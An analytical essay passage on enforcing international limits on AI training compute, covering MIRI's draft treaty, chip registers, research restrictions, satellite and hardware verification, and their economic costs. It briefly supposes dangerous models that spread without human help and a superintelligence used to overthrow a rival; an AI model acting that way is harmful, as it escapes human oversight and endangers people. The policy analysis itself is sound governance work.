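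In the best-known case, a gambler named Waldemar Ratzlaf went to a Nevada casino in 1988 with $100,000 in cash to pay off a debt. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he bought cheques from several banks, each for less than $10,000. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors still have to show that the defendant meant to avoid the report.

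A compute law could copy both parts. It would add together all the chips under common control, however many sites or subsidiaries held them, and make it an offence to divide a holding or a training run to stay below a limit. That would close the loophole in the 1990s export controls that let buyers link permitted computers. California's SB 53 already does something similar with revenue, counting a developer's together with that of its affiliates.

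Chips are harder to assign to one party than cash is. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but owned very few of them, renting the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A law that counted only the chips a company owns would miss almost all of OpenAI's computing power, while one that counted only the chips a company uses would let a cloud company hold an enormous stock in its customers' names and take it back at short notice. To measure breakout time, an enforcer would have to count the chips that each party could direct to a single job, and some chips would count twice.

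Someone also has to add up the separate amounts. A bank knows only about its own customers' accounts, and Ratzlaf visited a different bank for each cheque. Kryś and colleagues expect the same difficulty with cloud companies. A company might notice that a customer was running part of something larger, but it would struggle to prove it unless its competitors shared their records. Kryś and colleagues say work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly.

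Even complete records wouldn't help if the owners were independent. Ten companies that each bought 100,000 H100s to serve their own customers have no common owner, and none of them is trying to avoid a limit. Securities law goes a little further than banking law. American investors have to disclose a stake of more than 5 per cent in a public company, and those who agree to act together count as a single investor. A similar rule for compute would treat the ten companies as one from the day they agreed to combine their chips. But their breakout time would shrink that same day, so the enforcer would get very little warning.

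For private companies this may be a tolerable risk, because ten boards would have to agree to commit a serious crime together without anyone leaking the plan. A government can requisition every chip on its territory without the companies' agreement. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If the rival is a state, the holdings under its control therefore include every chip within its borders, however many companies own them. A limit on that total is a general cap on computing capacity, much like the country limits in the abandoned AI diffusion rule. To avoid such a cap, an enforcer must be able to notice when a government starts to divert ordinary companies' chips and stop it before the run is finished.

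## What enforcing a narrow threshold demands of the rest of the economy

To stop a forbidden training run before it finishes, an enforcer has to know where the world's chips are and roughly what they are being used for. A rule that forbids very little may therefore require a great many people to open their buildings, records and research to inspectors. The most detailed attempt to work out what this would involve is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. The team expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, and proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work on it worldwide, possibly for decades.

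### What the draft restricts, and why

MIRI's example international agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of such a run at around a million dollars. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but no one can test a model before it exists, and no one knows how much compute superintelligence would take. MIRI therefore sets the limit far below the frontier, comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

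They admit that this is still a gamble, which succeeds only if 10^24 FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement starts. They imagined it starting one or two years after publication, and one year has now passed. If efficiency tripled in that year, a run of 10^24 FLOP today achieves what took 3 × 10^24 FLOP when they wrote.

Models that predate the agreement have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. An enforcer can't stop people from using those models but might be able to stop large modifications.

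For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit all its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run on site. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. This would help expose illegal research, because a run that used an unknown method would be evidence that somebody had been developing new ones. Developers would need no permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

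Inspectors can check training runs only on chips they know about. Governments would therefore have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would keep their chips, but some would have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Each government would update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would still count until an official certified their destruction.

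MIRI chose 16 because it estimates that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. (The earlier figure of five years assumed 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak speed. MIRI assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, at 50 per cent.) Small users could therefore reach the lower threshold on their own but would find the upper one impractical. MIRI concedes that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably.

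The coalition would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory it couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inside the facilities, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

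The last part restricts research, which the authors say is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary because better methods steadily, and sometimes suddenly, reduce the compute that a capability needs. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach might need so little compute that no limit on training would cover it. The draft therefore bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, let people train it outside monitored facilities, or produce better AI chips.

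### What the draft leaves free

Under the draft agreement, people could keep using existing models, including those trained above the new ceiling. Companies could develop AI for particular jobs such as medical diagnosis or driving, and the coalition could approve training runs above the ceiling for such purposes. Factories could continue making AI chips. The agreement would not limit a country's income, its other industries or its research in other fields.

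Some provisions nevertheless reach well beyond large training runs. The United States and China could jointly limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, to prevent any country from stockpiling enough for a quick breakout. This general cap on computing capacity would be held in reserve.

The research limits also cover advances in making "AI-relevant chips or chip components". According to the paper, tracking chip production would have little effect on other products, because inspectors can easily tell an AI chip from a smartphone chip. But the paper also notes that the two share some manufacturing processes. A freeze on better ways of making AI chips could therefore slow improvements in smartphone chips too, and buyers of phones and laptops might be worse off as a result.

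Countries that refused to join would lose much more. Members would need authorisation to sell them any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, even if it had nothing to do with AI. That technology dates from around 2011, and manufacturers use such chips in cars and household appliances. To these countries, the narrow ban could feel much like a general restriction on their economies.

### How far the ceiling has to fall

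Suppose the enforcer starts with a higher ceiling than MIRI's, at 10^26 FLOP, because it believes that the dangerous capability currently takes slightly more than that. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, the number of years before the ceiling has to reach a lower level C is

t = ln(10^26 ÷ C) ÷ ln g

The table shows how long this takes at three rates. A threefold gain is at the low end of estimates for recent progress, tenfold is Epoch AI's best guess, and 1.5-fold is an invented figure for a world that has restricted research. The second column gives the number of H100s that could reach each ceiling in a year if they ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

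| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Years until the ceiling falls this far, at 1.5-fold | At 3-fold | At 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^25 | 800 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 10^24 | 80 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 10^23 | 8 | 17.0 | 6.3 | 3 |
| 10^22 | 1 | 22.7 | 8.4 | 4 |

After 8.4 years at the threefold rate, a single H100 could break the rule by running for less than a year. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so a home computer could break it by running for a year about one or two years later. Improvements in chips, which the calculation leaves out, would bring that date forward.

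The draft's 16-chip limit leaves even less room for reduction. The draft points out that if efficiency triples each year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks to a third of its size each year, from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. It questions whether anyone could monitor consumer computers and takes the view that trying would be wrong.

As research reduces the computing power needed to cross the threshold, an enforcer has to either inspect smaller and smaller machines or restrict the research. Limiting the yearly efficiency gain to 1.5-fold would delay by about fourteen years the point at which a single H100 is enough to cross the threshold. Either policy restricts people who have no intention of building anything dangerous.

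Lowering the ceiling would also take continual political agreement. At the threefold rate, the ceiling has to fall by almost 9 per cent a month. Under the draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could lower it at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either government could therefore stop the ceiling from falling by withholding its consent.

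### Whether research limits could work

It is reasonable to assume that an enforcer could hold the gain to 1.5-fold a year if the starting rate is threefold and Scher's guess about criminal penalties is right. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that such penalties would reduce the effort that goes into frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, a figure he calls speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, a reduction to 10 per cent would turn a threefold yearly gain into a 1.12-fold one. If progress depended on the square root of effort, because many researchers duplicate one another's work, the gain would be about 1.4-fold. With a tenfold starting rate, the square-root rule gives a gain of about twofold, and the ceiling reaches 10^22 in less than thirteen years.

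Scher lists 28 ways to check that people obey such limits. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most useful against secret projects. Rewards could encourage people to come forward. The American securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. At known AI companies, an AI system could review all the code, and auditors could work on site full-time, as inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

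Other methods on the list are much more intrusive, such as monitoring software on researchers' work computers, secure offices that ban personal devices, review of papers before publication, and sting operations. Scher thinks that the people with relevant skills probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so most people would never meet an inspector. But he warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

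Small experiments are the hardest to catch. Barnett's 2025 study found that eight H100s are often enough to run them, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A secret laboratory might still need many more chips to confirm that an idea works at scale. If it ran that test on a monitored cluster, inspectors reviewing the code could notice the unfamiliar method, but they would have no code to review if the laboratory had enough hidden chips of its own.

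The approach also assumes that people do the research. Criminal penalties deter people, and intelligence agencies can notice when well-known experts disappear into a secret project. Neither helps much once an AI system can do the work, because anyone who has the model can run more copies of it. Scher says AI will probably do a large share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time an agreement starts. Secret data centres would then be the main danger, since a project would need chips but no human experts.

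The draft agreement anticipated this problem but assumed it lay in the future. It said that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. If such models did exist, governments would have to control how people used them as well as how developers trained new ones. METR has since attributed much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance, which makes the draft's assumption hard to defend. By the draft's reasoning, an agreement signed today would probably have to include monitoring of AI use.

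Controlling how people use AI models would affect far more people than a limit on training. Scher describes software that scans users' requests and models' answers for signs of forbidden research. AI companies already scan for some dangerous uses, but proving to a foreign inspector that they scanned everything would be much harder. The alternative is to let chips run only approved models. He notes that the closest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

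### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into three tasks: supervising known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. It predicts that the search for hidden chips will fail first as the ceiling falls, because smaller clusters are harder to find. Inspectors can still watch each known chip however low the ceiling is, and only a few companies can make new ones.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site needs rows of cooling towers, which would look odd beside a modest building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre shipping container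 with ordinary air conditioning, and millions of other commercial customers each use at least as much electricity.

A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP is already close to the limit of what satellites can enforce, because 8,000 chips could reach it in a year. If efficiency triples every year, the same capability would need only 80 chips after about four years, and those would fit in a shipping container. Sales records, informants and tax inspectors could still find some clusters that satellites miss, but smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

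These estimates also hold only if nobody is trying to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that inspectors couldn't rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that about a million H100-equivalents have unknown owners. Ten thousand hidden H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about ten months, or 10^24 in three days. Lowering the legal limit would not stop such a project, because its owner is already ignoring the law.

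### What hardware can verify now

Some of the necessary tools already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that governments could already use cloud companies' billing records, electricity data, trade statistics, physical inspections and export controls. Cloud companies can also refuse suspicious customers. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work.

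The tools a treaty between rivals needs most are much less advanced. They include a tamper-resistant counter on each chip that records how many operations it performs, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and switches that disable a chip when its licence expires. The paper cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, and it puts the total at six to eight years or more. At the threefold rate, a ceiling that started at 10^26 FLOP would by then have fallen to between 1.4 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. One to eleven H100s could reach that ceiling in a year, and many older chips without counters would still be in use.

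Checking a chip's location should be possible sooner. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The paper cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. In November, Congress was considering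 adding the bill to its annual defence legislation.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March is weak by the standards of a global ban. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that officials could choose periodic audits instead of electronic checks, and that an owner who expects an audit can move the chips beforehand. A chip's location also does not show what it is computing. The bill covers only chips sent to or resold in foreign countries, while a global enforcer would also have to track chips in the United States.

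*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that hardware controls need only make cheating cost more than complying and ensure that a government that tampers with its own chips leaves evidence for inspectors. A state may be able to defeat the protection on one chip in a laboratory, but doing so for thousands would be very expensive. The paper treats a hidden flaw that a state inserts during manufacture as a greater concern, because it would affect a whole production run.

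It also expects many governments to reject remote off-switches, however well they work, because the switches would give the few countries that produce advanced chips power over everyone else's computers. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown might help. That requirement would suit a coalition better than a singleton, which by definition would not share the decision with an independent power.

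### How governments could lose the ability to act

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks what would prevent governments from restraining AI later if they choose not to now. He lists fifteen developments concerning the control of hardware, the erosion of training thresholds, the creation of dangerous models, and politics. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, a new and much more efficient approach to AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can operate and spread without human help.

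Much of his argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The files for the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. If a company trained a dangerous model and then deleted it, no one could prove to a rival government that every copy was gone. A single successful violation would therefore force an enforcer to start monitoring small clusters.

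Barnett thinks that if efficiency kept improving, control through computing power would probably become infeasible eventually, for example when one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. But nobody can say in advance how much progress or how many untracked chips would be too much, so he recommends early steps that he considers cheap. Governments would track chips, keep their manufacture concentrated, steer small users towards rented computing power, pay for research on monitoring, and make AI companies report what their models can do.

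These steps would do far less economic harm than a halt, but they would harm some people more than others. Universities and start-ups that had to rent computing power would depend more on the five companies that already own most of the world's AI chips. Countries that hoped to build their own chip industry would have to give up that plan or convince the existing powers that they could be trusted. Even if a government never imposed the ban, these steps would help the largest companies and the leading chip producers keep their position.

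Political support for a ban may also weaken over time. Barnett expects restraint to become more painful as people come to rely on AI for their work and investors pay for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. Letting people keep using existing models would help, but only while those models are safe to run.

### How the costs compare with a general cap

A ban like MIRI's would mostly restrict AI developers, owners of large clusters, chip manufacturers, and thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, while a cap on wealth or growth would restrict almost everyone. The ban would affect many more people if its computing limit fell low enough to cover home computers, or if the enforcer had to monitor everything people ask AI systems to do. Even then, most people would lose some privacy, rather than some income as they would under a cap.

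An enforcer that capped wealth to prevent a forbidden training run would still have to look for chips. Governments already collect taxes and measure national output, but those records would not reveal the run, and no tolerable cap would make it unaffordable. The cap would therefore add its own economic cost to the surveillance that a narrow ban needs.

The loss of growth under a narrow ban could still be large. In an invented example, the world economy would grow by 3 per cent a year without more advanced AI and by 10 per cent with it. After ten years under a ban, output would be 34 per cent higher than at the start, but 48 per cent lower than with advanced AI. If the enforcer also imposed a general cap of 1 per cent on annual growth, output would be only about 10 per cent higher than at the start and 57 per cent lower than with advanced AI. The narrow ban accounts for most of the loss in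 this example because advanced AI is assumed to bring an enormous boom. If advanced AI would have made little difference to growth, nearly all of the loss would come from the general cap.

A cap on computing capacity is a stronger alternative to the narrow ban. The draft considers dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them. A country might then take a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. The draft rejects the idea because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because it is optimistic that inspectors could track chips and check how owners used them. An enforcer with less confidence in its inspectors has a better reason to cap the number of chips. But the cap, too, would protect it less over time if research continued, because once 80 chips were enough for superintelligence, it would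 matter little whether the world had 20 million or 200 million.

A narrow ban tends to spread, as advocates of a general cap argue. MIRI's ban on one kind of training run leads to a register of chips, controls on factories and limits on research, and may lead to monitoring of AI use. But these measures all concern computing, and none gives the enforcer a reason to hold back farming, housing or medicine. Someone who valued privacy and free research highly enough might prefer slower growth to this much inspection, but a cap on growth would not remove the need for that inspection.

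### A ban that only has to last for a while

These difficulties matter less if the ban is temporary. MIRI wants the agreement to give the world "breathing room" to make critical infrastructure more resilient and to learn how to design superintelligence safely. The draft agreement suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) and broadly agree on which methods work. A threshold that would eventually fail is then good enough if it holds until the restrictions are lifted.

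If safety research needed five years, a ceiling that started at 10^26 FLOP and fell threefold a year would end at about 4 × 10^23. Thirty-three H100s could reach that in a year, so enforcement would be difficult but might still be possible without limits on research. If safety research took twenty years, the enforcer would need limits on research from the start. Even if the ceiling fell only 1.5-fold a year, it would end at 3 × 10^22, which two or three H100s could reach in a year.

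Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. According to the draft, a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so it proposes preparing for a much longer one. It also argues that better defences alone probably would not make the ban unnecessary. Some AI-enabled attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may always be cheaper to carry out than to prevent. Attackers may also have the advantage at first, even where defenders eventually gain it.

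Any chips that countries added during the ban would also make ending it more dangerous, as Forethought warned about Plan A. MIRI's draft includes an optional limit on chip production that would reduce this danger, so even a temporary ban may need a general cap on computing capacity towards its end.

The argument also depends on why the enforcer wants the ban. Reliable safety methods would remove the reason for the threshold if the enforcer fears an accident that would kill everyone, but not if it fears losing its supremacy, because a rival could use a safe and obedient superintelligence to overthrow it. An enforcer that fears being overthrown would have to maintain the threshold, and keep restricting research or inspecting ever smaller machines, for as long as it intended to rule.
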